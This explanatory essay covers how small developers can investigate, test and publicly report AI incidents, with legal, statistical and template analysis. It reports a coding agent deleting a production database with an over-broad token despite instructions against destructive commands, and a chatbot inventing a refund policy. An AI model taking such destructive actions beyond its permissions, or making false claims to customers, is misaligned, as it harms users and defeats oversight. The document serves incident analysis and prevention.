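Suppose the founders restore the missing sentence and run the request 598 times without a failure. If the true failure rate had been 1 in 200 and the change had done nothing, the chance of this result would have been only 5%. That is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but the agent could still fail once in 1,000 requests.

Smaller improvements take far more testing to detect. The founders would need about 9,400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400 at the usual 5% significance level. A small developer is unlikely to do this for every change to its instructions.

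It would be easier to change the calendar tool so that it rejects any cancellation without a scope. This check is ordinary code, so a short test can show that it works whatever the model sends. The agent might still choose "series" by mistake, so the tool could also ask the studio owner to confirm before it cancels more than one class. The founders could then truthfully say that they have fixed the problem of missing scopes and reduced the harm from wrong ones, without claiming to have fixed the model.

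### What providers' safety frameworks cover

When a small developer's own records don't explain why the model misbehaved, it has to rely on the provider. Sidhu and colleagues examined how the public safety and security frameworks of eleven AI developers cover monitoring after release. They marked eight practices for each developer as explicitly present, ambiguous or not mentioned. All the developers except Microsoft and NVIDIA, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were marked as not mentioning one of these practices, "downstream attribution".

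The result suggests that most of these frameworks contain little about what happens inside other companies' products. It is weak evidence about what the developers do, because Sidhu and colleagues read only public documents and state that their survey does not cover all internal practices. A company may also explain elsewhere what its safety framework omits. For example, they found no mention of reporting channels for Google DeepMind, although Google has a form for reporting AI vulnerabilities.

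The two positive marks are also for different things, and neither would explain the cancelled classes. NVIDIA's is for watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify text or images as the output of its models. A watermark would only confirm that a model had produced an output, which the founders already knew. Microsoft earned its mark for Azure AI Foundry Observability, a product that customers can use to monitor their own applications. It could help the founders collect better logs.

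### What providers could owe their customers

When a customer reports an incident with a request identifier, the provider could answer a few factual questions:

- Which snapshot handled the request?
- Did a safety filter block or change anything?
- Did a known fault affect the request?
- Had the provider changed the router, filters or sampling logic in the days before?

None of these answers would fully explain the model's behavior, but they could save a small developer a lot of wasted work. If the founders learned that a known fault had affected the request, they could stop rewriting their instructions. If they learned that nothing had changed, they would have more reason to examine their own tools and retrieved documents.

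The provider could also keep the relevant logs for longer once a customer reports an incident. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a limited period by default and extending that period if somebody needs to investigate. They also want developers to keep a change log for each new model version and give it to investigators on request. Sidhu and colleagues propose timestamped records of model updates, changes to safety layers and changes in access to tools. Both proposals are mainly about keeping evidence for an investigation, so a provider could follow them without telling its customers anything.

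Incidents involving retired snapshots are harder to investigate. A provider could keep a retired snapshot running for a few months so customers with an open incident could rerun their requests. This would tie up expensive computing equipment for very few users, so it might be reasonable only for serious incidents. For an incident involving a €600 refund, a dated list of known faults would probably be enough.

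Privacy is a good reason not to keep every conversation. Logs can contain names, medical details and business secrets, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from data that a company has tried to anonymise. That reason is weaker when a customer asks about its own request, because the customer sent the data. Most of the questions above can also be answered without the conversation text. Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers for customers with zero data retention, so a provider can store some technical facts without keeping the conversation.

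OpenAI is trying a different compromise called Private Safety Processing, which runs automated safety checks for customers who have zero data retention. The customers have to set up storage that they control. A similar arrangement might let a customer keep the full evidence of an incident and share it with the provider only when necessary. However, OpenAI designed the system to detect misuse, and a three-person company might struggle to set it up.

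Trade secrets are a stronger objection to publishing training data, model weights or the exact rules of a safety filter than to giving yes-or-no answers about filters. Competitors could copy the methods, and attackers could use the rules to avoid detection. Yes-or-no answers still carry some risk, because someone could send thousands of test requests and work out the rules from the answers. A provider could reduce this risk by answering only about reported incidents and limiting how many incidents each customer can report.

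Providers sometimes decide that an explanation is worth the loss of secrecy. In 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem with an explanation that its customers could not have demanded. In the postmortem, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company said that it does not typically share so much technical detail about its infrastructure, but that the scope and complexity of the problems justified it.

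A small developer also has no way to check the provider's answer, and the provider may worry that admitting a fault will lead to claims for compensation. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest secure programmes in which investigators can examine the model and its supporting code, on the provider's premises if necessary. This would protect most trade secrets and let somebody other than the provider test its explanation. But the investigators would need technical skills, and Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may not have them.

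## Why would a small developer report at all?

Once the booking company's founders know why their chatbot falsely promised a refund, they have to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. In most cases, no law requires them to report it. A public report would take time and might drive customers away, and much of the benefit would go to other developers.

### What a report costs

Suppose the founders spend twelve hours collecting logs, working out a timeline and writing an account. That is a tenth of a three-person company's working week. They may also want a lawyer to read the draft. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports that some US lawyers who handle data breaches charge $500 an hour and partners at elite firms about $1,500. Even at the lower rate, two hours of advice would cost more than the €600 the studio owner lost.

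Each studio pays €600 a year, so if two of the forty studios that saw the false promise leave after reading the report, the company loses €1,200 a year. Some of those studios might never have noticed the error without the report.

The report could also lead to more claims. The owner who cancelled already has a copy of the conversation and can claim the €600 without any report. The other studios may not know that the promise was false. If a quarter of the forty acted on the promise, the company could face ten claims worth €6,000 in total. If the report admitted that nobody had tested refund questions, it would help those customers argue that the company was careless.

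Publishing the details of a failure can also help somebody repeat it. This matters little for a false refund, but a great deal if questions worded a certain way make the chatbot reveal a studio's client list, because other companies that use the same kit may have the same fault and be unable to fix it themselves.

### Contracts with suppliers and insurers

The founders should read their contracts with the model provider, the kit's vendor and the host before they publish, but these may not forbid a report. A confidentiality clause typically restricts disclosure of information received from the supplier, and a publicity clause typically restricts use of the supplier's name or logo. Depending on the wording, either may leave the company free to describe how its own product behaved. The founders' instructions and logs are mostly their own material, but a support engineer's private explanation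 of an unannounced fault might be confidential. The founders can ask the supplier for permission to publish it, or leave it out.

Schwarcz and colleagues note that standard US general liability policies typically require a company to notify its insurer of an accident that "may result in a claim". A founder with such a policy should therefore check it before publishing an account that invites claims. How much to put in writing for the insurer is less clear, because as of 2023 no court had squarely decided whether a company that shares a lawyer's confidential analysis with its cyber insurer can still keep that analysis out of a lawsuit.

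### How lawsuits changed security reports

Companies that suffer cyberattacks have faced the same choice for years. Between 2020 and 2022, Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with these attacks. During discovery in a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Confidential communications with a lawyer are generally "privileged", or exempt, so many companies have their lawyer hire the investigators.

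Two court rulings, the first in 2020, made lawyers doubt that privilege would cover an investigator's report. About half of the 23 lawyers interviewed said they now normally told investigators not to write a final report. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Lawyers also often told investigators not to recommend improvements, so the victim's technical staff could lack the information they needed to prevent another attack.

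This caution seems excessive, since most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit and few of those lawsuits reach discovery. The law firms most committed to secrecy mainly handled smaller incidents, which are less likely to lead to expensive litigation. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that these firms may be protecting their own business, but acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it.

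A three-person company that followed the same advice would lose the record it needs to make its next repair, and a court could still demand the evidence that remained. When the health insurer Premera tried to withhold technology audits from before a 2015 breach, a court refused to let it because the audits were a normal part of its business. US courts would probably treat a chatbot's routine logs the same way. In Europe, parties to a lawsuit generally have weaker powers to demand documents, though anyone can use a published report.

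Lawsuits over digital products are also becoming more common. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that fear of these lawsuits has kept companies from sharing incidents as he had hoped. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) cites a jury verdict in March against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. McGregor advises companies to have their in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. The booking company has no in-house lawyer, but its product is much less likely to cause the kind of harm at issue in those cases.

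### Does openness lead to more claims?

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Since 2001, the University of Michigan Health System has told patients about medical errors and offered them compensation. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program* (2010) compares the health system's records from before and after this change, between 1995 and 2007.

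| Measure | Before | After full implementation |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The rate of spending on liability fell by 59%. The fall in lawsuits is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 42% to 78%). But malpractice claims were declining across Michigan in the later years of the study, and there was no comparison group, so the researchers do not conclude that openness caused the fall. They conclude that the hospital system adopted the programme without increasing its claims or costs. The hospital system also employed its own doctors, had its own insurance company and often accepted legal responsibility, which made it easier to offer a settlement quickly.

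The Michigan programme combined a private conversation with an offer of money. The founders' nearest equivalent would be to write to the forty studios, explain the error and refund anyone who relied on it. The study therefore provides some reassurance about telling customers, but little evidence about publishing a report for strangers.

Other medical results are mixed. *Breaking the Silence*, an article about nurses in Saudi Arabia, summarises research on a 2002 Pennsylvania law meant to increase disclosure of errors. Claims per 1,000 admissions did not change, and claims involving disclosed errors settled for much more than other claims. Hospitals may have been more likely to disclose the worst injuries, which would cost more in any case.

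Many US states have "apology laws", which prevent a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Ho and Liu, who found that malpractice payments were $32,342, or 13%, lower in states with such a law. Patients may have settled sooner because they felt better treated, or injured people may have received less than they should have.

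For security incidents, Wei and Heim cite a study of US laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. This is good evidence that reporting can protect the public, but it does not show whether companies that reported a breach faced more claims than those that kept quiet. None of these studies measured this for small software companies.

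### What the company gains

A public report can get a supplier's attention. Railway changed its API within a week of Crane's post about PocketOS, although the company said the work had already begun. But that post had millions of views. The founders' report might get fifty, so they would probably do better to send the request identifier and saved conversation directly to the model provider first, and publish afterwards.

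Publishing also warns other developers. Crane's post led at least one Railway customer to add another backup. Private reports spread more slowly. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) complain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that people tell only one company about flaws that affect everyone. A warning is worth a lot to the next company with the same fault, but that company does not pay the writer for the twelve hours it took.

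The effect of a report on customers' trust is harder to predict. Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake detection company, told Bloomberg Government that cybersecurity problems tend to become public eventually (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). The founders have a good reason to explain the mistake before somebody else does if the forty studios are likely to discuss it with each other, but they have less to gain if only one studio noticed.

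In the same article, McGregor argues more broadly that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes. He points out that air travellers can know how safe flying is per mile.

Suppose 100 companies sell booking chatbots and each handles 2,000 conversations a month. Ninety are careful, and their chatbots invent a policy once in 20,000 conversations. Ten are careless, and theirs do so once in 500. The careful companies produce nine false policies a month and the careless ones produce 40. A customer who knows only the combined rate, about one in 4,100, may apply it to every company. That makes the careful ones look about five times worse than they are, and the careless ones about eight times better.

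Statistics for each company would correct this, but a single voluntary report would not. If one careful company publishes its only failure of the year while the careless ones publish nothing, it appears to be the least reliable of the hundred. McGregor's argument gives careful companies a good reason to want a system that covers everyone and records how much each chatbot is used, but it gives any one of them little reason to report first.

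Reporting might also help a company defend itself in court. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, told Bloomberg Government that a company that took part in safety monitoring and made improvements has evidence that it acted reasonably. This would help the founders if they fixed the chatbot after their report, but the report would hurt their defense if they left the fault in place and the chatbot misled another customer a month later.

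### Four kinds of protection

Lawmakers and industry groups have proposed ways to make reporting less risky. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. The table shows how four kinds of protection would apply to the false refund.

| Protection | What it would do for the booking company | What would remain |
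|---|---|---|
| Privilege for the report | Keep the founders' admission about testing out of court | The logs, the founders' testimony and the €600 claim |
| Waiver of penalties | Very little, because no regulator is likely to fine it | Customers' claims |
| Anonymity | Keep its name from competitors | Details that could identify an unusual product |
| Delay before publication | Allow time to fix the fault and tell customers | All the other costs, later |

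A legal privilege can protect an incident report without protecting the facts in it. For example, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, would bar anyone from using a developer's report, or material created only to prepare it, as evidence against that developer. A victim could still sue and prove the case with information from other sources. Under a similar rule, a studio owner's lawyer could not obtain the founders' report, but could demand the chatbot's logs and ask the founders under oath whether they had tested the chatbot.

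The bill would not protect the booking company, because it covers only developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as significant risks to national security or public safety. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) is much broader and would have the standards institute NIST support voluntary reports of AI flaws, including flaws that have harmed nobody. The founders could probably take part, but the substitute text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), gives reporters no privilege, confidentiality or protection from lawsuits.

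Proposals for safe harbours have a similar gap. The pilots that GovAI proposed in 2026 are for frontier AI developers. IAPS's older proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, is also for frontier developers, and suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part. Lawmakers would have to design something different for a company that buys access to a model.

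A waiver works for pilots because the regulator can suspend their certificates. The closest equivalent for a small developer may be the model provider, which can cut off the developer's API access. A provider could promise not to suspend a customer over a mistake that the customer reports in good faith. The provider would give up little by promising this, although it would need an exception for deliberate misuse.

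Anonymity is a weaker protection than it appears. Wei and Heim cite research showing that people fear identification even when a system keeps no names. Investigators also find it difficult or impossible to ask follow-up questions about an anonymous report. Such a report would not help the other studios either, because it would not tell them that their own booking company had misled them.

A delay suits faults that somebody could exploit. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia and Cisco, has drafted a timetable for sharing security incidents that involve AI agents. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would:

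- notify affected organisations as soon as possible
- send a confidential report within four business days
- publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate
- report on repairs within 90 days

The two deletions at Railway show how much the deadline matters. The earlier customer lost a database on Monday 13 April. A public report 30 days later would have appeared on 13 May, almost three weeks after PocketOS lost its own database. A confidential report would have been due by Friday 17 April, leaving a week to warn other customers that the API deleted volumes immediately. A developer can often delay the details of a fault and still publish a short warning right away.

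The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the alliance's scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, in August as a draft for public comment. The scheme has no formal safe harbour. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies, but they had not yet had to report anything embarrassing under it.

Legal protection alone may not persuade companies to join. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for US railways, modeled on its aviation system, but Wei and Heim found that only 23 of about 800 railway companies had taken part. Some participants later left because they thought it ineffective.

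### Protecting the report without hiding the harm

The main objection to all these protections is that they can keep victims from learning they have a claim. The studio owners have the most to lose. Moran's bill would still let them sue using independent evidence, but an owner who does not know that the refund promise was false has no reason to look for that evidence.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who once reported his own mistake to NASA, worries in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that companies will come to treat damage to their reputation as a safety reason for secrecy. He would keep reports confidential but make the lessons public, with narrow exceptions that expire and that someone else can review. The company could correct errors and point out dangers, but it would not decide alone what to publish.

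That would help other developers more than it would help the forty studios. Schwarcz and colleagues' proposal is better for victims because it would protect a company's investigation but require the company to disclose a standard set of facts. In the false refund case, the founders would have to tell each studio what the chatbot had promised, when, and what the real policy was. Their analysis of why it happened, including the missing tests, could not be used in court. The company would still have to pay customers who relied on the promise, as it should, but would no longer be penalised for investigating its mistake thoroughly.

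A privilege of this kind usually depends on secrecy, so it fits a confidential report better than a public one. But apology laws show that secrecy is not essential, since a patient can repeat the apology to anyone but cannot use it as evidence. A law could treat a published post-incident report the same way, provided the company had already told the affected customers.

Reports of near misses need much less protection, because nobody has a loss to claim for. If the accountant stops the studio owner from cancelling, the owner keeps the €600. The founders can then publish the chatbot's false reply, what caused it and how they fixed it with little risk of a lawsuit, and other companies can learn as much from that account as if the owner had lost the money.

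## What should a public report contain?

Crane's post about PocketOS named the model, the editor and the host, but did not give clock times or the number of rental firms that lost data. Four groups have published lists of what an AI incident report should include. Small developers can borrow from all four, although none of the groups wrote mainly for a small company's website.

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form that providers of high-risk systems would send to a national authority. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for the OECD, seven of them mandatory. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists "key components" for a compulsory reporting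 system. Sidhu and colleagues (2026) compared these three proposals and then wrote five principles and a template of their own.

| | European Commission | Perset and colleagues | Dixon and Frase | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Start, end and detection dates; date the provider learned that it had to report | Date of first known occurrence (optional) | Start and end dates | Start, detection and end dates |
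| System | Name, registration number, software version, serial and batch numbers | Name and version (optional) | System card, model card and datasheet | Model name and version (mandatory) |
| Harm | Type; estimated number of users affected | Type and severity; amounts optional | Type and seven severity factors | Type, who suffered it and how; numbers optional |
| Causes | Likely cause at first, root causes in the final report | The AI system's link to the incident, from a list | Technical and other contributing factors | Suspected factors, from a list and in words |
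| Setting | Intended purpose and who operated the system | Industry, task and level of autonomy | Purpose and existing safeguards | Autonomy, connected tools and known safeguards |
| Near misses | Outside the reporting duty | Included as hazards | Compulsory | An open question |

All four proposals cover when the incident happened, which system was involved and what harm followed, but differences in detail affect who is counted. The Commission, for example, asks for an estimate of "users affected". If the AI system in the PocketOS case is Cursor's agent, its only affected user was PocketOS, because the rental firms and the people waiting for their cars never used it. Sidhu and colleagues count users and non-users separately, so a report in their format would include those firms and people.

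Even an "end date" can mean several things. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission doesn't explain whether it is the day somebody repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, the data came back that weekend, and by 28 April Railway had added a delay to its API. Sidhu and colleagues choose the date on which the system returned to normal, but a reporter still has to decide which system that means.

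More seriously, the OECD's seven mandatory criteria don't require a reporter to give the date, the model or the version. They cover only a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Incident databases may not make up for this. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found that neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC had a field for the application's version or the incident's severity or cause.

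### Why the proposals differ

The Commission's form helps an authority sort cases. Officials need to know quickly whether somebody died or a power station stopped, so the provider classifies the harm, sends what it knows and says when to expect its next report, and a full account of the causes can come later. Several fields, such as the batch number and the "manufacturer awareness date", suit physical machines much better than chatbots.

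Dixon and Frase are more interested in finding causes, so they want technical documents. A model card describes a model's intended use and test results, and a datasheet describes its training data. A small developer could link to the provider's published model card, but could not write a datasheet about data it has never seen. Dixon and Frase also want near-miss reports to be compulsory, because near misses differ from incidents only in outcome and can reveal what prevented the harm. They would keep hazard reports voluntary.

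The OECD's criteria are best for spotting patterns, because fixed lists of industries, tasks and types of harm let analysts compare thousands of cases from different countries. A policymaker could learn from such data that customer service chatbots often cause financial losses, but the booking company's founders would not learn which setting to change. Perset and colleagues began with 88 possible criteria from four existing sources. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three and added 19 others to fill gaps. Three of the four sources were the OECD's own, so a criterion may have recurred partly because the OECD was already collecting it.

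Sidhu and colleagues try to serve several purposes by splitting the report into stages. The initial report contains only what a reporter can reasonably know, and more technical detail can follow. They also tell reporters to describe what the system did without explaining it, and to put suspected causes in a separate field. This separation would have helped with PocketOS. The OECD monitor's statement that the agent misinterpreted its task is an explanation, and probably wrong. An observation would be "The agent sent a request to delete the volume."

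The Commission has a second form, for companies that train the largest models. It published the form on 4 November 2025 and based the fields on the EU's code of practice for such models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what the code requires, including the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. These headings are better suited to describing a small developer's failure than serial numbers are, although small developers don't have to use the form.

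### A core set for the first hour

Most readers of a public report are customers, suppliers, other developers or others who may need to act on it. A field belongs in the report if it could change what one of them does. By this standard, the report should include the model version but can omit the industry code, since a developer with the same fault needs the warning whatever its customers sell.

The core set below combines the four proposals with lessons from the failures at PocketOS, Railway and elsewhere. It is not an existing standard. The report should also include a date, a version number and a contact address.

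| Field | What to write | What a reader can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Event and dates | What the software did; when it started, when somebody noticed and when it stopped | Whether to check their own records for that period |
| Model and access route | The model snapshot, and whether requests went through the provider's API, a cloud platform or a vendor's product | Whether their own software could have the same fault |
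| Tools and permissions | What the software could read, change or spend, and which actions needed a person's approval | Which permissions to remove |
| Harm | Who lost what, and how many people; for a near miss, what prevented the loss | Whether they are affected and how urgently to act |
| Notice and remedy | What the company told affected people, when, and what it offered them | Whether to make a claim |
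| Failure rate | The number of failures and the number of uses or test runs | How many tests of their own they would need |
| Suspected causes | Each contributing factor, with the evidence for it | Which of their own settings to inspect |
| Fixes | What has changed, with dates, and what is only planned | Whether to start using the product again |
| Unknowns | Open questions, and who might be able to answer them | Whether to wait for an update or offer evidence |

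Two people who have kept logs could probably complete the report in an hour. One could look up the dates, the model and the permissions while the other counted the affected customers and wrote down what the company had told them. Nobody has timed this, and the estimate does not include an investigation. A company without logs would have to write "unknown" in half the fields, but that would at least warn its customers that it cannot yet explain the failure.

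The permissions field is the main addition to the four proposals. Sidhu and colleagues come closest by including a description of the system's autonomy and its connections to outside tools, but two coding agents can use the same tool with very different permissions. The PocketOS agent's token allowed every operation on the account. A reader who knows this can check their own tokens in a few minutes without understanding the model.

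A public report should say how the developer accessed the model, because a vendor's product may add instructions or shorten documents before a request reaches it. If one developer reports a fault through the provider's API and another reports the same fault through Cursor, the model is more likely to be the cause. If all the reports come from Cursor users, Cursor's software is worth checking, although the pattern could also arise because many developers use Cursor.

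Dixon and Frase include frequency, meaning how often affected people experience the harm, among their severity factors. A developer trying to reproduce a fault also needs to know how many attempts someone else made. For the agent that cancelled sixteen classes, the founders could write "one failure in 200 logged requests before the fix, none in 598 reruns of the failed request after it". If they had never counted the requests, "one failure, number of requests unknown" would be more honest than "rare".

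The first version should include the notice field, even though the forms for authorities concentrate on other things. If a customer who has received no message reads that the company has written to "all affected studios", either they were not affected or the company missed them. The report should also give the dates of the false replies, because the customer needs them to check their own conversations and find out which is true.

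### Known, estimated or unknown

Sidhu and colleagues want reporters to label dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. A public report could use the same labels for every entry, as long as the writer gives a reason for each. The booking company's report on its false refund promise might include these:

- Known: 40 studios received the false promise, according to the chat logs.
- Estimated: about 10 studios acted on it, because three of the 12 that have replied did so.
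- Unknown: whether the provider changed anything that week. The company asked on 14 April and has had no answer.

Giving the reason for an estimate lets readers judge the entry for themselves. Studios that lost money are more likely to reply, so the true number is probably below 10, which readers couldn't tell from "estimated: 10" alone.

"Unknown" needs the most explanation because it can mean that nobody has looked, that no record exists or that another company has the answer. A founder who hasn't looked can still do so, but can't recover a log the company never kept. If the company knows something but has decided not to publish it, the right word is "withheld".

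The labels also help with statements made by the AI system. It is known that the PocketOS agent produced a message claiming it had guessed. The reason it sent the deletion request is still unknown, even with that message.

The Commission's high-risk form handles uncertainty with two general statements at the end. One is a disclaimer that a report does not establish that its content is complete or accurate, or that the AI system failed. In the other, the submitter affirms that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the form for the largest models similarly protects against a report being treated as an admission. A general disclaimer would look strange on a public page beside a plain account of a chatbot's false promise. Labels on individual entries are more useful because they show readers exactly which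 facts are in doubt.

### What the fuller version adds

The core set gives people enough to protect themselves. A fuller report, perhaps a month later, should let another developer check the company's reasoning. It would add:

- a timeline with clock times and a time zone
- the instructions that applied, and the log of requests and tool calls, without private details
- the safeguards that existed beforehand, and why each one failed
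- the input, settings and number of runs in each test
- how long the harm lasted and how much of it the company could undo
- what the company or its suppliers had promised customers about safety
- the remaining tasks, each with an owner and a deadline

Most of the important events at PocketOS happened within minutes, but clock times are easy to leave out of a report. Even the Commission's form has a "date and time" field for detection that only accepts a date.

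Dixon and Frase recommend recording existing safeguards because this can reveal gaps in them. For PocketOS, the list would include Cursor's Plan Mode, the instructions against destructive commands, Railway's backups and the 48-hour delay on its dashboard. A reader would want to know which were switched on, which did not apply to this kind of request and which the agent ignored, since each case would need a different fix.

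The Commission also wants a provider's final report to state whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate. Most small developers have no formal risk assessment, but they could instead state whether they would still give the software the same job with the same permissions.

According to the Future of Life Institute, companies under the EU's code for the largest models update the authorities every four weeks until they have resolved an incident, then send a final report within 60 days. A team of two could not keep to that schedule for every false refund. They could instead promise a fuller version by a single date and publish it by then, even if they can only report that the provider never replied.

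### The core set for PocketOS

The table fills in the core set for the PocketOS deletion, using public accounts by Crane, Railway and the press. A fact counts as "known" if someone with direct access to it has stated it publicly and nobody involved has disputed it.

| Field | Public facts | Label | Still blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and dates | On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the storage volume that held the production database. Railway recovered the data that weekend | Known | Clock times of the deletion and the recovery |
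| Model and access route | Claude Opus 4.6, through Cursor | Known | Cursor's version and settings; the exact model ID it requested |
| Tools and permissions | The agent could run commands and read a file with a Railway token that covered the whole account. The API did not ask for confirmation | Known | Whether Cursor was set to ask for approval |
| Harm | On Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Firms that had joined in the previous three months were missing from the restored backup | Known | Number of firms and customers; money lost |
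| Notice and remedy | Crane helped firms rebuild their bookings and described the deletion on X | Known | What PocketOS told the firms and when; any compensation |
| Failure rate | One deletion | Known | Number of similar tasks the agent had done without one |
| Suspected causes | A credential mismatch, a token with too much access and an API with no delay | Known | Why the agent chose to delete a volume |
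| Fixes | Railway added a 48-hour delay to volume deletions through the API | Known | Changes at PocketOS and Cursor; whether the delay covers whole projects |
| Unknowns | How the agent found the production volume's identifier | Unknown | The session log and the instructions to the agent |

Most of the table comes from Crane's original post. It adds only the recovery, Railway's fix and the doubt about which deletions that fix covers. The table is mainly useful for showing what's missing, because readers can easily overlook gaps in a post as long and vivid as Crane's but are more likely to notice an empty box.

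PocketOS could supply most of the missing details from its own records. It knows how many customers it has, what it told them, what it asked the agent to do and whether it has replaced the token. It may need Cursor's help to report the Cursor version and settings. The agent's reason for choosing a deletion might be the only detail that nobody can supply, and other developers don't need it to limit a token or keep a separate backup.

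The table also leaves things out. Crane described customers standing at a rental counter while the staff had no bookings to look at, and that description probably did more to get Railway's attention than any form would have. A founder can publish both a written account and the form, with the form first for readers who only have a minute.

A later version of the report should include the other Railway customer's loss on 13 April and note that nobody has said whether an AI agent was involved.

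### How to date a correction

Any first report will contain mistakes, and other people will copy them. A separate post, like the one in which Crane announced the recovery, is easy to miss. A company should keep its report at one address, put the newest correction at the top and leave the old statement readable underneath. If PocketOS had published its report this way, the list of changes might have looked like this:

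| Date | Earlier entry | New entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2026 | Three months of data lost | Data recovered | Railway restored the database over the weekend |
| 28 April 2026 | The API deletes volumes at once | The API now waits 48 hours | Railway's blog post |
| 18 June 2026 | Known: the delay covers all deletions | Unknown: the delay may not cover whole projects | A reply from Railway's support team to another customer |

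The June entry moves from "known" to "unknown". Companies may find this correction embarrassing, but without it, a customer who relied on the delay while clearing out old projects could lose a live database. The reason column lets readers judge how strong the new evidence is. A support reply justifies a warning but does not prove that the fix is incomplete.

Sidhu and colleagues suggest that the body receiving a report should give it an identifier, which later versions can cite. A company that publishes on its own website can use the date and a version number instead. It should send important corrections directly to the customers concerned and to anyone it sent the original to, including incident databases, because few people return to a page they have already read.

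### What to leave out or delay

Live passwords and tokens should never appear in a report, and Crane rightly removed his from the command he published. Removing a token from the report does not make it safe, since copies may remain in logs, screenshots and the agent's session. The company should cancel the token before writing the report.

A chatbot conversation may still contain personal data after names are deleted, such as an email address, an injury or the name of the only yoga studio in a small town. The founders can usually replace the conversation with a short description, such as "a customer asked whether cancelling a yearly plan would bring a refund". If the exact words matter, they can ask the customer for permission or invent a similar question and test that it produces the same fault.

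Agarwal and Nene would keep the submitter's name, email address, news sources and any "extra information" out of a database's public records. Hiding contact details makes sense, but the extra information might include the detail that explains the failure. Removing specific facts is better than removing whole fields, and the model snapshot should almost always stay.

Unfixed weaknesses are harder to judge. When Crane published his post, Railway's API still deleted volumes immediately. But an attacker would have needed a customer's token, and Railway's documentation already warned that the operation was permanent. Naming the operation therefore helped customers far more than attackers. If anyone could have deleted a volume without a token, Crane should have told Railway privately and published only advice on making a separate backup until Railway fixed the fault.

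The same reasoning applies to instructions for repeating an attack. The OECD's criteria include optional "steps to reproduce the incident", which help whoever has to repair the fault. For an accidental failure such as the false refund, the steps can be public, and other developers can try the question on their own chatbots. If hidden text in an email made an assistant reveal customer records, the public report should describe the kind of attack but leave out the text. The company can send the text and the request identifier to the provider and the vendor.

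A report should mark each omission and give a date for reviewing it, for example "exact wording withheld until the vendor releases a fix, or until 30 May". Otherwise readers may assume the company never had the information, and a temporary delay can easily become permanent.

### The case against one template for everyone

Agarwal and Nene argue that general categories miss what matters in particular sectors. Their categories for telecoms and energy include voltage fluctuations and faulty smart meters, which are relevant to an electricity company but not to a booking company. A hospital would want to record the patient's condition, and a bank the number of wrongly refused loans. A form that included all of this would be far too long for two people to finish in an hour.

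Even two failures at the same small company can require different evidence. A developer needs the customer's question, the articles the search returned and the reply to understand a false refund promise, but needs the commands, the permissions and the state of the backups to understand a deletion. A single form will either have many empty boxes or have headings so broad that people can write almost anything under them.

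Fixed choices can also push a writer towards the wrong answer. The template by Sidhu and colleagues lists "model issue", "system issue", "user behaviour" and "external factors" among the suspected factors. Railway might classify its missing delay as a system issue, while PocketOS might classify it as an external factor. Analysts tallying the answers would then count one fault under two headings. Free text avoids this problem but is harder to count, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative reports.

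None of the four proposals includes a trial in which small companies filled in the form and other developers tried to use the results. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test the OECD's criteria and expect some authorities to make more of the criteria mandatory. The core set here has had no trial either. A simple trial would give a dozen developers the PocketOS table and another dozen Crane's post, then count how many in each group found the risky token in a sample project.

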